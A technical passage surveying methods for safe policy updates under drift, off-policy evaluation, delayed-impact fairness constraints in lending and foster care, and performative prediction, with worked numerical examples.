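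SPIN's violation rate exceeded its 5% target at the two faster speeds. With 10,000 runs at each speed, chance is an unlikely explanation. The trend model may be one cause, since the experiments used only a few seasonal features, which were not expected to fit exactly. Other possible causes are the bootstrap's error in finite samples and the repeated use of test data. The excess may also be larger than it looks, because the paper's text halves δ once to set each bound, but the printed pseudocode halves it twice, leaving 1.25% for each. If the experiments used the pseudocode's version, the violation rate should have been at most 2.5%.

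SPIN's violation rates rose when it used more of the data for testing. With 25% of the data, the rates at speeds 1 to 3 were 3.6%, 5.1% and 5.4%. With 75%, they were 4.6%, 6.5% and 7.0%. If small samples were the main problem, the rates should have fallen. A poorly fitting curve would explain the rise, because more data makes the bounds narrower without moving them closer to the truth. But a larger test set also lets more candidates pass, which gives SPIN more chances to make a mistake.

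Forecasting without a safety test led to violations in 38% to 40% of cases with drift and 9.4% of cases without drift. The extra freedom from skipping the test also brought little gain, with improvements of 0.22, 0.16 and 0.19 at speeds 1 to 3.

The second simulation used a simulator of type 1 diabetes approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. The patient's insulin sensitivity and other characteristics moved back and forth between two known configurations. The policies calculated each insulin dose from the patient's blood glucose and the size of the next meal, using a formula with two adjustable numbers. The existing policy set these numbers close to their best initial values, much as a doctor would at a first visit.

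This is a harder test of the method because the simulator's equations are nonlinear and a policy's performance need not follow the chosen features. SPIN's violation rate stayed near the target, while the stationary test's rate again exceeded it under drift. The two methods improved performance by similar amounts. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the stationary test sometimes found better policies than SPIN did, but also released worse ones that offset the gain. These results are less precise than those for the recommender because each combination of settings was run once and the violation rates had to be estimated from observed returns.

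### Long episodes and recorded probabilities

Importance sampling becomes unreliable when an episode contains many decisions. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability, and the candidate policy would choose the first with probability 0.6. After 20 decisions, the average squared importance weight on the last reward is 1.04²⁰ = 2.2, so 100 episodes from the old policy are about as informative as 46 from the candidate. After 200 decisions, the average is about 2,500, and 100 episodes are less informative than one from the candidate. Testing an insulin policy that sets a dose at each meal therefore takes far less data than testing one that adjusts a pump every minute.

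High variance often just prevents an update, but it can also lead to an unsafe one. Suppose each day ends with a penalty that averages −10 under the current policy and would average −12 under the candidate. Each day has 20 decisions, and the candidate would choose the first action with probability 0.9 instead of the current policy's 0.5. Most recorded days get a weight close to zero, because the candidate would rarely have made the same choices. The few days on which the current policy chose the first action at least 16 times account for nearly all of the correct average.

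In about 55% of data sets with 100 days, no such day occurs. The candidate's estimated average is then about −0.5, better than the true −12, and the residuals show little sign of the problem. SPIN would usually release the worse policy. Adding a constant to every day's score to make them all nonnegative would reverse the error, since the absence of such days would then make the candidate look worse.

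Prognosticator has a second version that reduces the variance. It fits the curve to the observed scores and multiplies each episode's squared error by its importance weight, so episodes that are unlikely under the candidate have little influence on the fit. The forecast is biased in small samples, but the bias disappears as data accumulate. Chandak and colleagues found that this version worked well in the diabetes simulation, where the unweighted version could not reliably follow the trend. SPIN uses the unweighted version.

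The system also has to record the probability of each action when it acts. Estimating these probabilities afterwards can cause large errors, because the weight is a product of one ratio per decision and errors in the ratios compound. In the last example, suppose someone estimates the old probabilities of the first and second actions as 0.45 and 0.55, when both are 0.50. After 20 decisions, the average weight is 5.7 instead of 1. If the score arrives at the end of the day and is positive, the candidate looks almost six times as good as it is.

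### Repeated tests and later episodes

SPIN runs a new test every few episodes. Ideally, each test would use fresh records, but that would waste data, so SPIN keeps the old test records and adds new ones. If the early records by chance make high doses look better than they are, they will also bias the tests of later candidates that use high doses. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge this source of error and argue, from their simulations, that it can be negligible compared with the error from assuming stationarity.

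Even with fresh data, the tolerance applies to only one test. A user who wants a 5% limit across 20 tests could set each test's tolerance to 0.25%, but fewer good candidates would pass.

The formal guarantee covers one future episode. When SPIN plans to keep a policy for several episodes, it tests the average performance over all of them. This average can favor a candidate that becomes worse than the current policy in later episodes. For example, a candidate that starts 3 points ahead and loses 1 point of its lead per episode has leads of 3, 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 over six episodes. Its average lead is 0.5, but it is worse than the current policy in the last two episodes.

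SPIN could instead require the candidate to pass a separate test for each of the six episodes. The tests would not need a smaller tolerance, because a candidate that is worse in some episode can pass all six only if the test for that episode is wrong. Shifty needed no smaller tolerance for the same reason when it tested a whole range of proportions.

The guarantee also concerns expected performance, so a policy can satisfy it and still have occasional disastrous days. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) extends the method to the whole distribution of returns. For each past episode, it estimates the probability that the new policy's return would have been at or below a given score. It then forecasts this probability with the wild bootstrap. Repeating this for several scores and dividing δ among them gives a band for the whole distribution. A clinic could use the band to limit the share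 of days with dangerously low scores, in addition to constraining the average score.

This extension assumes that each of these probabilities follows the chosen time features, which is a stronger assumption than that the average changes smoothly. The paper tested it on a simulated recommender with 1,000 past episodes and a forecast one episode ahead. Bounds that ignored drift failed to contain the true distribution once the user's interests changed, and they were far off when the changes were fast. The bootstrap bounds were more accurate but wider. They are also approximate, and their error shrinks in proportion to 1/√L, where L is the number of past episodes.

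### Later estimators

Newer methods try to improve either the estimates of past performance or the way they are extended into the future. In *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments*, Liu, Chandak and colleagues (2023) try to improve the estimates. They assume that rewards change only at known dates. They use old data only to predict rewards, and correct the prediction with new data. For example, if old ratings predict an average of 3.8 for a recommendation policy and the weighted new ratings are 0.3 lower than predicted, the estimate is 3.5.

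A poor prediction makes this estimate noisier but does not bias it. Liu and colleagues also use the new data to rescale the predictions, which adds a small bias that disappears in large samples. They tested the method on film ratings by about 2,000 users, divided into 24 periods of 60 days. The confidence intervals had the intended coverage and were narrower than those of other valid methods. Simply pooling old and new data gave invalid intervals, even when the pool included only one earlier period.

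These intervals cover only present performance, so a safety test for the future still needs a forecast. When Liu and colleagues used their estimates in a regression like Prognosticator's, the forecasts for the next time interval were more accurate than those from other estimates, except on the film ratings with small samples.

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) introduces OPEN, which predicts each episode's performance from the performance in earlier episodes instead of from the time features. OPEN was designed for drift that the policy's own actions cause, but it also applies to other drift. It assumes that the rule linking one episode's performance to the next stays the same.

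Fitting this rule is difficult because the earlier performances are noisy estimates. Suppose each episode's deviation from the long-run average is 0.9 times the previous one's, plus random variation. If the noise in the estimates has the same variance as the true performance, ordinary regression gives a factor of about 0.45, no matter how long the record is, so its forecasts return to the average much faster than the true performance does.

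OPEN first predicts each noisy estimate from the one before it, then uses the predictions in the main regression. The previous estimate is related to the true performance but uncorrelated with the new error, so this removes the bias in large samples if the rule is linear. In the diabetes simulation, where the drift did not depend on the actions, OPEN's forecasts were more accurate than the weighted version of Prognosticator's. The OPEN paper attributes this to Prognosticator's sensitivity to the number of seasonal features. OPEN gives a single forecast without a confidence bound, so it cannot replace SPIN's test on its own.

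A third approach is to use past dates that resemble the future one. In *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025) argue that Prognosticator's estimates are noisy when each period contains few observations, and that a simple regression on time extrapolates badly. Their estimator, OPFV, uses records that share a feature with the target date, such as the day of the week or the season. To forecast a Monday from records spread evenly over the week, it gives Mondays a weight of 7 and other days a weight of 0, in addition to the usual weights for the change of policy. A separate model, fitted to all the data, predicts any remaining change between the past dates and the target.

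This requires at least some matching dates in the records. The estimate is unbiased if rewards for the same person and action are the same on matching dates, or if the model correctly predicts how they differ. For example, a shop that uses last December's sales to forecast next December's will get too high a forecast if demand has fallen by 10% and the model misses the fall. A more specific feature can make the dates more alike but leaves fewer records. Two years of data contain about 104 Mondays, but only eight to ten are in December. Shimizu and colleagues use the data to choose a feature that balances bias against variance. In their experiments with synthetic and real recommendation data, OPFV forecast future performance substantially better than existing methods.

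## Constraints on the later effects of a decision

Most of the constraints so far limit approval rates or error rates, but a lender can approve two groups at equal rates and still leave one of them worse off a few years later. A borrower who repays a loan builds a better credit record, while one who defaults may struggle to borrow again. The delayed impact of a decision is its measured later effect on the person concerned.

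### The outcome curve

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied this problem with a simple model of lending. An applicant's credit score determines the probability ρ that they will repay. Repaying raises the score and defaulting lowers it, while a refusal has no effect on average. In their experiments, a repaid loan adds 75 points and a default removes 150, so a borrower's expected change is

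75ρ − 150(1 − ρ).

This is positive if ρ is above two-thirds. But if the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it profits only from applicants whose ρ is above 80%.

The outcome curve shows how a group's average score changes as the bank approves a larger share of the group. The bank starts with the highest scores, so each further loan goes to someone less likely to repay. Suppose that 20% of group A repay with probability 0.9, another 20% with probability 0.7 and the remaining 60% with probability 0.4. Their expected changes are +52.5, +7.5 and −60 points. Averaged over the whole group, including people the bank refuses, the curve is:

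| Share of group A approved | 20% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in score | +10.5 | +12 | 0 | −6 | −24 |

A bank that only maximises profit approves 20% of the group. Approving between 20% and 42.5% raises the group's average score by more than the profit-maximising policy does, which Liu and colleagues call relative improvement. Between 42.5% and 60%, the average score still rises, but by less than under the profit-maximising policy (relative harm). At 60%, the harm threshold β₀, the average score does not change, and above that rate it falls (active harm).

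Profit maximisation alone never causes active harm if the bank's break-even point is above the borrowers', as it is here. Liu and colleagues consider this the usual case, because a bank can lose the whole loan but earns only the interest.

### When equal rates harm a group

Demographic parity requires the bank to approve both groups at the same rate. Suppose 70% of group B repay with probability 0.95 and the rest with probability 0.6. Without a constraint, the bank would approve only the 70% of B who are more likely to repay, and only 20% of A. To equalise the rates, it can approve more of A or fewer of B, and the cheaper choice depends on the sizes of the groups.

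Let a be group A's share of all applicants. Let u_A(β) and u_B(β) be the bank's expected profit on the next applicant in each group once it has approved a share β of both. The bank keeps raising the common rate as long as the weighted sum of these profits is positive. Demographic parity therefore causes active harm to A if the sum is still positive at the harm threshold:

a · u_A(β₀) + (1 − a) · u_B(β₀) > 0.

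In the example, the bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. At an approval rate of 60%, the next applicant in A has an expected profit of 0.4 − 4 × 0.6 = −2, and the next in B has 0.95 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.75. The sum of these profits, weighted by each group's share of applicants, is positive if A makes up less than 27% of applicants. The bank then approves 70% of both groups, and A's average score falls by 6 points. If A makes up between 27% and 60%, the bank approves 40% of both groups, which is the best rate for A. If A makes up more than 60%, the bank cuts B's rate to 20%, and A gains nothing. The same constraint can harm a group, help it or leave it unchanged, depending only on the group's size.

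Equal opportunity, as Liu and colleagues define it, requires equal true positive rates, so the bank must approve the same share of the people who would repay in each group. In the example, if A supplies 25% of applicants, the bank approves 40% of A and the group's average score rises by 12 points, whereas demographic parity would lower it by 6. But if A supplies less than about 19%, equal opportunity also causes active harm.

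Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose instead that 30% of A repay with probability 0.95 and the rest with probability 0.05. A profit-maximising bank approves only those 30%, and so approves 89% of the people in A who would repay, compared with 79% in B. If A supplies 25% of applicants, equalising these figures means lowering A's approval rate to about 26.5%. Liu and colleagues prove that neither criterion is always better for the disadvantaged group.

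They then applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Black borrowers made up 18% of the population and white borrowers 82%. When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of black borrowers, while equal opportunity raised it about as much as profit maximisation did. When a default cost ten times the profit, the bank lent more cautiously and none of the policies caused active harm.

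The scores and repayment rates in this experiment are real, but the changes of +75 and −150 points are assumptions, and the result depends on them. If a default removed only 75 points, group A in the example would gain on average even if the bank approved everyone. A constraint that raises lending is also more likely to help if the bank underestimates a group's scores, because the bank then lends that group too little.

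Liu and colleagues also suggest dropping the fairness criterion and maximising the disadvantaged group's average score directly, subject to a limit on the bank's lost profit. This avoids loans that hurt the borrowers, but the bank must know the outcome curve.

### Repeated decisions

The lending model covers a single round. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes simulations in which D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues at Google repeated the decision over many rounds, with each borrower's repayment or default changing the score used the next time. As in the one-round model, a lender bound by equal opportunity sometimes lent too freely to the disadvantaged group, and the gap in credit scores grew wider than under a profit-maximising lender.

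However, the disadvantaged group received many more loans in total. Whether the constraint helped therefore depends on the measure of welfare used, credit scores or access to credit. The user of a delayed-impact constraint must choose the measure before running any test.

The simulations also showed that equal true positive rates in every round do not guarantee equal rates overall. Suppose a lender approves 50% of the people who would repay in the first year and 90% in the second, in both groups. If one group has 100 such people in the first year and 300 in the second, its overall rate is 80%. If the other has 300 and then 100, its overall rate is 60%.

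*Simulating Eutopia* (2026) reports less favourable results for equal opportunity in a later lending simulator. Objectives based on equal opportunity left a fifth to a quarter of each group without a single loan, and the disadvantaged group's access declined over time. This does not contradict the earlier result, which compared the group's loans with what a profit-maximising lender would have granted. But it strengthens the case for measuring fairness by outcomes and shows how much can happen after the first round.

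Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask when a fairer policy is also better for the lender once applicants return with changed scores. If fairness means improving the position of the worse-off group, giving fairness some extra weight benefits the lender when disadvantaged applicants at its break-even point would be less costly to it in the next round if approved than if refused. With Liu and colleagues' numbers, a borrower at the 80% break-even point gains 30 points on average, so lending a little more freely could plausibly benefit the lender later.

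Borrowers do not always benefit when the lender does, however. If the lender counts both wrong approvals and wrong refusals as losses, it can benefit when applicants become less likely to repay, because an applicant who will almost certainly default is easier to classify than one at the break-even point.

All these results depend on a model of how decisions change people. *FairSense* (2025), which simulates lending, opioid risk scoring and predictive policing, likewise warns that its results are only as valid as its model of the environment. A bank rarely knows how a loan will affect a given applicant's savings two years later, and it cannot learn this from a simulation.

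### Testing later effects from records

Weber and colleagues designed an algorithm called ELF (Enforcing Long-term Fairness) that needs no such model. It needs records of past decisions, the probability with which the old classifier made each one, and a later measurement for each person. Write I for this measurement, with larger values better, and τ for the lowest acceptable average. The constraint for one group is

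g(θ) = τ − E[I | group] ≤ 0,

where the average is the one that would result from using the new classifier θ. If τ is the group's average under the old classifier, the constraint requires that the new one not make the group worse off.

Running the new classifier on old records shows what it decides, but not what would have happened to the people whose decisions it changes. ELF therefore multiplies each recorded impact by an importance weight w, the new classifier's probability of making the recorded decision divided by the old classifier's. The average of these weighted impacts estimates the average impact under the new classifier, so ELF does not need to model how the impact depends on the person and the decision.

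Suppose the old rule approved half of a group at random. The average impact, measured as a change in savings, was −1 for people it approved and +0.5 for people it refused, so the group's average was −0.25. A new rule would approve 80%. Approved people then get the weight 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and refused people 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the new average is

0.5 × 1.6 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.7.

With τ = −0.25, g is 0.45, so the new rule violates the constraint. A rule that approves only 20% would have an average of +0.2 and easily satisfy it.

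ELF's safety test applies the t bound or Hoeffding's inequality to τ − w·I for the held-out members of the group. The test needs more or less data depending on how much the new rule differs from the old one. If impacts have a standard deviation of 1 among both approved and refused people, about 25 typical records are enough for the rule that approves 20% to pass at δ = 0.05. A rule that approves 45% improves the average by only 0.075 and needs about 740 records.

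The algorithm can also test several groups at once. It releases a candidate only if every test succeeds, so the individual tests don't need a smaller tolerance, as with Shifty's tests over a range of proportions. However, the printed pseudocode for several groups runs the test on all the records, including those used to choose the candidate. This would break the guarantee, because the proof uses only the held-out records.

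Weber and colleagues also prove that ELF is consistent, meaning that if a suitable model exists, the probability that ELF returns a model that meets the constraint approaches 1 as the amount of data grows. An algorithm that always returned No Solution Found would be safe but not consistent. The theorem assumes that some model satisfies the constraint with a margin, that similar models have similar costs, and that the candidate search finds the model with the lowest estimated cost. It does not give the number of records needed.

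The margin matters when τ is the old average. If the old classifier is already the best possible for the group, no model does strictly better, so the theorem gives no guarantee. ELF will then usually return No Solution Found, even if a new classifier would be more accurate without harming the group. A user who can tolerate a small decline can avoid this by setting τ slightly below the old average.

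### The foster-care experiment

Weber and colleagues tested ELF on records of young people in the American foster-care system. The classifier uses five features to predict whether someone will have a full-time job after leaving care. Such a prediction could influence, for example, whether the person receives extra financial aid. The researchers partly resampled the job labels so that they depended on both the features and race.

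The later effects were synthetic. Each person's impact was

α · prediction + (1 − α) · random number,

where the prediction is 1 for a job and 0 otherwise, and the random number averages 2 for white youth and 1 for black youth. In the main experiment, α was 0.9. ELF had to keep the average impact for each race at or above its level under the old classifier, with a tolerance of 0.1 per group.

In 500 trials for each amount of data, ELF never returned a model that violated either constraint. With fewer than 1,000 records it returned no model, and with 4,096 it returned one in 91% of trials. The comparison methods were ordinary logistic regression, Fairlearn, Fairness Constraints and Seldonian algorithms with constraints on prediction or error rates. Their models always violated the constraint for black youth, and often or always violated the one for white youth.

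ELF sacrificed some accuracy when data were scarce. With 1,000 records, its models were 83% accurate, compared with over 90% for the other methods, but the gap narrowed as the data grew. ELF also had to satisfy a constraint that accuracy be at least 75%. When predictions had less influence on the impact, ELF needed more data to find a solution, but it still returned no violating model.

With no failures in 500 trials, the true failure rate is probably below 0.6%, far under the permitted 10%. This is strong evidence that the test works when its assumptions hold. The trials are weaker evidence about the other methods, because none of them had access to the impact data. Their failures show that constraints on predictions don't necessarily protect later outcomes, but they don't show that these methods are worse at enforcing the constraints they were given.

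The synthetic impact also simplifies the problem. The random number doesn't depend on the classifier, so a group's average impact changes only with its share of positive predictions. The constraints therefore only require the new classifier to predict a job at least as often as the old one did in each group. An ordinary safety test on prediction rates could have enforced this if its user had known the formula for the impact, which ELF did not need. However, no one in the experiment is harmed by a positive prediction, whereas real aid or credit can help some people and hurt others.

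### What the records must satisfy

ELF's estimate is correct only if a given decision has the same effect on a given person whichever classifier made it. Weber and colleagues argue that a loan has the same effect whether a neural network or some other model recommended it. This assumption is reasonable if the decision is only whether to grant a fixed loan. It fails if the bank also uses the new model to set the interest rate, or if staff trust the new model more and stop checking its recommendations, because the recorded effects are then those of a different treatment.

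The old decisions must also have been drawn at random with known probabilities. Weber and colleagues remark that many classifiers satisfy the support condition automatically because they give every label a positive probability, but this holds only if the decisions are drawn from those probabilities. If a bank computes a repayment probability of 0.7 for an applicant and approves everyone above 0.5, the applicant's true probability of approval is 1, and a weight based on 0.7 is wrong.

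Randomizing decisions can be hard to justify. Valdrighi and colleagues raise ethical concerns about experimenting with people's lives, as when a court decides bail by a coin toss. A lender could limit the randomness, for example by approving only 5% of applicants below its threshold. But to evaluate a new rule that approves everyone below the threshold, the lender would weight each of those approvals by 20, so a few people would dominate the estimate.

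Human overrides cause a different error. Suppose half of the applicants have a secure job, but this isn't recorded. A loan changes the savings of people with secure jobs by +1 and those of everyone else by −3, for an average of −1. If loan officers gave loans only to people with secure jobs, the average recorded impact among approved applicants would be +1. For a rule that approves 80% at random, ELF would estimate 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.9, but the true average is −0.7. More data would make the estimate look more certain without correcting it.

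The later measurement must be available for people the lender refused as well as for those it approved, but a bank may be able to track only its own borrowers. Training an accurate classifier with ELF also requires knowing whether each person would have repaid, and Srinivasan notes that lending records may contain this only for people who received loans. The foster-care task avoids this problem because one can observe whether someone found a job regardless of what the classifier predicted.

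The theorem treats τ as a fixed number, but τ is an estimate when it is the old classifier's average impact. Weber and colleagues compute it from all the records, including those in the safety test, so chance errors in τ and in the weighted average partly cancel. They use 60% of the records to choose the candidate and 40% to test it. With that split, a new classifier almost identical to the old one but very slightly worse would pass the test for one group about 5% of the time, half the permitted rate. If τ came from a separate sample as large as the test set, the errors would add up, and the classifier would pass about 18% of the time.

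The test could omit τ when it compares the new classifier with the old one. The average of (w − 1)·I equals the new classifier's average impact minus the old one's, so a confidence bound on this average covers the uncertainty in both. This version of the test can also need far less data. In the savings example, the rule that approves 45% would need about ten records instead of 740, because the test only has to detect that refusals leave this group better off than approvals do.

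### Changes while the outcomes mature

ELF's guarantee, like any based on old records, can fail if the world changes after the bank has collected its data, and a delayed outcome makes this more likely. Suppose the bank makes its recorded decisions in year 1 and measures savings in year 3. It trains a classifier and uses it in year 4, and the effects of the classifier's decisions appear in year 6. The guarantee for years 4 to 6 then relies on data about what loans did to people between years 1 and 3. With an outcome that takes ten years, the bank would be relying on the effects of loans it made more than a decade earlier.

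Changes in conditions such as interest rates, wages and house prices can alter the effect of a loan in that time. Liu and colleagues limit their analysis to one round partly because, over longer periods, economic conditions may matter more than the lending policy. In the savings example, the new rule, which approves 20%, had an average impact of +0.2, compared with −0.25 for the old rule. If the economy improves and the average impact of a loan rises from −1 to +1, the new rule's average becomes 0.6 and the old rule's 0.75, so the rule that passed the test is now worse for the group. The tolerance δ does not cover this reversal, and the bank would not see it in the savings data for another two years.

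Methods for other kinds of change only partly help here. Shifty's weights can correct for a different mix of applicants, but this assumes that people with the same value of T respond to a loan as they did before. SPIN can forecast a trend, but it needs many past episodes, and few are complete when outcomes are delayed. If each year's applicants form one episode, ten years of lending with a two-year delay give only eight complete episodes, and the next group of applicants comes three episodes after the last complete one. A straight-line forecast from these data has a standard error three times that of a simple average, even if the trend is straight.

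A lender could shorten the delay by measuring savings after six months instead of two years. The records would be more recent, and conditions would have less time to change before the new classifier's effects were measured. But the guarantee would cover only the first six months, and a borrower whose savings look healthy at that point may still default in the second year.

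## When decisions change the population they are applied to

Interest rates and wages would have changed whichever classifier the bank had used, but other changes happen because of the classifier. Chen and colleagues point out that people who want a loan may respond to a lender's policy by changing their features or no longer applying. In the paper that introduced OPEN, Chandak and colleagues call drift passive if its causes are external, active if the system's own past actions cause it, and hybrid if both kinds of cause are present.

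Passive drift doesn't depend on which candidate model the lender releases, so the lender can use one forecast of the future population for all of them. Under active drift, each candidate changes the population differently, and the lender's records show only how people responded to models it has already used.

### A model that applicants respond to

Suppose a lender requires that at most 10% of the borrowers it approves default. Its old rule ignored bank balances. In its records, half of the applicants have more than $1,000 in the bank. Of these, 6% default, compared with 20% of the others. A new model approves everyone with more than $1,000. Its default rate on the records is 6%, so it passes the safety test if there is enough data.

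After the release, half of the applicants with low balances borrow from relatives for a few days to get above $1,000. They are no more likely to repay than before. The model now approves 75% of applicants, and its default rate is

(0.50 × 0.06 + 0.25 × 0.20) / 0.75 = 10.7%.

Reweighting the records doesn't help. Even if the lender correctly predicts that 75% of applicants will have high balances and gives Shifty this figure, the estimate stays at 6%. The weights change the proportion of high-balance applicants, but the new high-balance applicants are a different kind of borrower from those in the records, so within-group stability fails. ELF's weights correct for a change in the lender's decisions, but here applicants change their behavior before the decision.

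A model can also change who applies. The lender's earlier model approved fewer women in region b, and its approval gap was 0.04 when 20% of female applicants came from that region. If some women in region b stop applying and their share falls to 15%, the gap rises to 0.055, above the limit of 0.05. Shifty could handle this shift if the lender knew the new share. But a candidate model that approved more women in region b would discourage fewer of them from applying, so the lender would need to forecast the share separately for each candidate model.

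### Stable and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) treats the deployment distribution as a function of the model. This function, D(·), is called the distribution map, and D(θ) is the population that results from using model θ. The lender needs g(θ; D(θ)) ≤ 0, but a test on records collected under its old model θ₀ checks only whether g(θ; D(θ₀)) ≤ 0. A 2023 overview with the same main title warns that the available data generally cannot be used to tell how any other model would perform after its release.

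Perdomo and colleagues therefore assume that similar models lead to similar populations. A map is ε-sensitive if

W( D(θ), D(θ′) ) ≤ ε · ‖θ − θ′‖

for all pairs of models, where W is the Wasserstein distance and ‖θ − θ′‖ is the distance between the models' parameters. They also assume that the map itself never changes, so releasing the same model twice must produce the same population. This rules out external drift.

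A model is performatively stable if it has the smallest loss on the population it creates, so retraining on that population would return the same model. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a smaller loss when each is judged on the population it creates.

One of their examples, a biased coin, can be restated as a lending problem. A bank has equal numbers of applicants with high and low credit scores. It predicts that a share 0.5 + θ of the high-score applicants and 0.5 − θ of the low-score applicants will repay. If the bank charged everyone the same interest, the true shares would be 0.7 and 0.3. But it charges higher interest where it expects more defaults, which makes repayment harder, and lower interest where it expects fewer. The true shares become 0.7 + 0.25θ and 0.3 − 0.25θ, so ε is 0.25.

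The bank starts with θ = 0 and retrains after each round on the repayments it has just observed.

| Model | θ | Predicted repayment, low scores | Actual repayment, low scores | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 50% | 30% | 0.250 |
| Round 1 | 0.200 | 30% | 25% | 0.190 |
| Round 2 | 0.250 | 25% | 23.8% | 0.181 |
| Round 3 | 0.263 | 23.8% | 23.4% | 0.179 |
| Stable | 0.267 | 23.3% | 23.3% | 0.179 |
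| Optimal | 0.400 | 10% | 20% | 0.170 |

If μ = 0.2 is the effect of the score when interest is equal, the stable value is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε). The optimal model's predictions are wrong by 10 percentage points, yet it has the smallest error. This is because exaggerating the difference between the groups pushes more low-score borrowers into default, and default rates close to 0% or 100% make outcomes easier to predict. "Optimal" here refers only to the bank's loss.

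Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal. They identify conditions under which the performative risk (a model's loss on the population it creates) is convex, which makes the optimum easier to find. Without special conditions, neither stability nor optimality implies the other, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also notes.

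### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. Here γ (not the discount factor) is the smallest curvature of the loss as the parameters change, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change with the parameters or the records. In the bank's case γ and β are both 2, so the distance shrinks by a factor of four per round.

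Without such conditions, retraining may never converge. Suppose a model predicts a single number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one-half and 1 otherwise. With retraining, the prediction then alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A traffic forecast could behave similarly if drivers crowd onto whichever road is forecast to be clear.

Perdomo and colleagues also simulated lending with 18,357 real credit records. Applicants could alter three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, without changing whether they would default. With repeated retraining, the model settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly but failed to settle when they responded strongly. Updating the model by one small step per round also made it settle when responses were weak, although none of the tested response strengths (ε) satisfied the theorem's condition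 for that method. The condition is therefore sufficient but can be much stricter than necessary. A formula generated the applicants' responses, so the simulation doesn't show how strongly real applicants respond.

Retraining on a finite sample each round can get close to the stable model with high probability, but the theorem requires ε < γ/(2β) and a very large number of records. With ten features and one outcome, halving the distance to the stable model takes about 2,000 (2¹¹) times as many records per round.

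### What a constraint certified in every round implies

Suppose the bank also requires that at least 24% of its low-score borrowers repay, and has enough data to ignore sampling error. Before round 2, it tests the new model on data from round 1, when 25% repaid. The model passes, but after its release only 23.75% repay. The next test returns No Solution Found, which counts as safe, but the bank is still using a model that violates the constraint.

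The test in each round evaluates the new model on the old model's population, g(θₜ₊₁; D(θₜ)). If retraining converges, the old and new models' populations become more and more alike. So if every new model truly satisfies the constraint on the old model's population and g is continuous, the stable model also satisfies it on its own population. Models released before convergence can still violate the constraint on their own populations. Once the model stops changing, an ordinary safety test on fresh data is enough, because the source and deployment populations are the same.

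If retraining doesn't converge, the constraint can hold in every test and fail after every release. Suppose bank balances and credit-card use predict default equally well until the lender relies on one of them. The lender starts by approving people based on their balances, so applicants inflate them. Retraining then switches to card use, because the people it would approve have a 6% default rate in the latest records. Applicants respond by adjusting their card use and no longer inflating their balances, so the next retraining switches back. The people each model approves have a default rate of 6% when the lender tests the model and 10.7% when it is in use.

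The convergence theorem also assumes that each round picks the model with the smallest loss from the same fixed set. A safety test that rejects some candidates changes which models are picked, so convergence would need a separate proof.

A known limit on ε allows a stricter test. If H changes by at most L per unit of change in a record, a lemma in the paper by Perdomo and colleagues implies that the average of H moves by at most Lε‖θₜ₊₁ − θₜ‖ after the release. The algorithm can add this amount to the upper bound on g and release the model only if the sum is at most zero. For the bank's second round, the amount is 2.5 percentage points, which would have stopped the release. This is twice the actual change because the formula covers the case where the whole shift falls on low-score borrowers.

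The lender that looks at bank balances cannot use this test because its decisions have a threshold, so no finite L exists. Even when L is finite, the user must justify the value of ε, and data from only one or two past models cannot establish it for all models.

### Allowing for a wrong forecast of the response

*Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (Xue and Sun, 2024) starts from a forecast of how the population will respond to each model and shows why that forecast is likely to be wrong. If the average record shifts by an unknown linear function of the model's parameters, a few past models reveal only part of that function. For example, a lender whose past models differed only in the weight they gave to income can't learn from them how applicants would respond to a different weight on bank balances.

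Their method builds an ambiguity set around each forecast population, containing all populations within a Kullback-Leibler distance ρ of it. For each model, it computes the worst average loss over that model's set. If the true response lies within the sets, this worst loss is at least as large as the true average loss. As with the Wasserstein balls, a dual formula reduces the search over populations to a search over one number.

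A rough forecast of how applicants will respond can greatly reduce the radius of the ball. In the balance example, a lender that expected no response would forecast a default rate of 6% among approved borrowers. The ball around this forecast would need a radius of at least 0.016 to include a population with the true rate of 10.7%. If the lender expected a quarter of the low-balance applicants to respond instead of half, it would forecast 8.8%, and the radius would only need to be about 0.002.

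The extra caution gives a worse result when the forecast is right. In a toy problem from the paper, a model is a number θ between −1 and 1, and its loss is θ times an outcome. Suppose the outcome is forecast to be normally distributed with an average of 1 + θ and a standard deviation of 1. The ordinary method then chooses θ = −0.5, while the robust method with ρ = 0.08 chooses −0.3. If the forecast is right, the robust choice has a higher average loss, −0.21 instead of −0.25. In the worst case within the radius, its average loss is lower, −0.09 instead of −0.05.

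This bound leaves out sampling error and limits an average loss instead of a gap between groups, so it is not yet a high-confidence guarantee of fairness.

### Estimating drift that depends on past actions

In performative prediction, the population depends only on the current model, but in other settings the damage from past decisions can build up. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a robot that receives a daily reward of 10 if it runs and 8 if it walks, but running wears out its motors and lowers all later rewards. If each run lowers them by 1%, a robot that always runs collects about 634 in 100 days, compared with 800 for one that always walks. Running still gives the higher reward on each day, so a method that treats the wear as external to its decisions will keep choosing to run.

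SPIN's forecasts have the same weakness. Suppose the old policy ran on 10% of days, and a candidate would run on 90%. Under the old policy, rewards fall by an average of 0.1% a day, which suggests a decline of about 10% over the next 100 days. Under the candidate, they would fall by 0.9% a day, or about 60% over the same 100 days.

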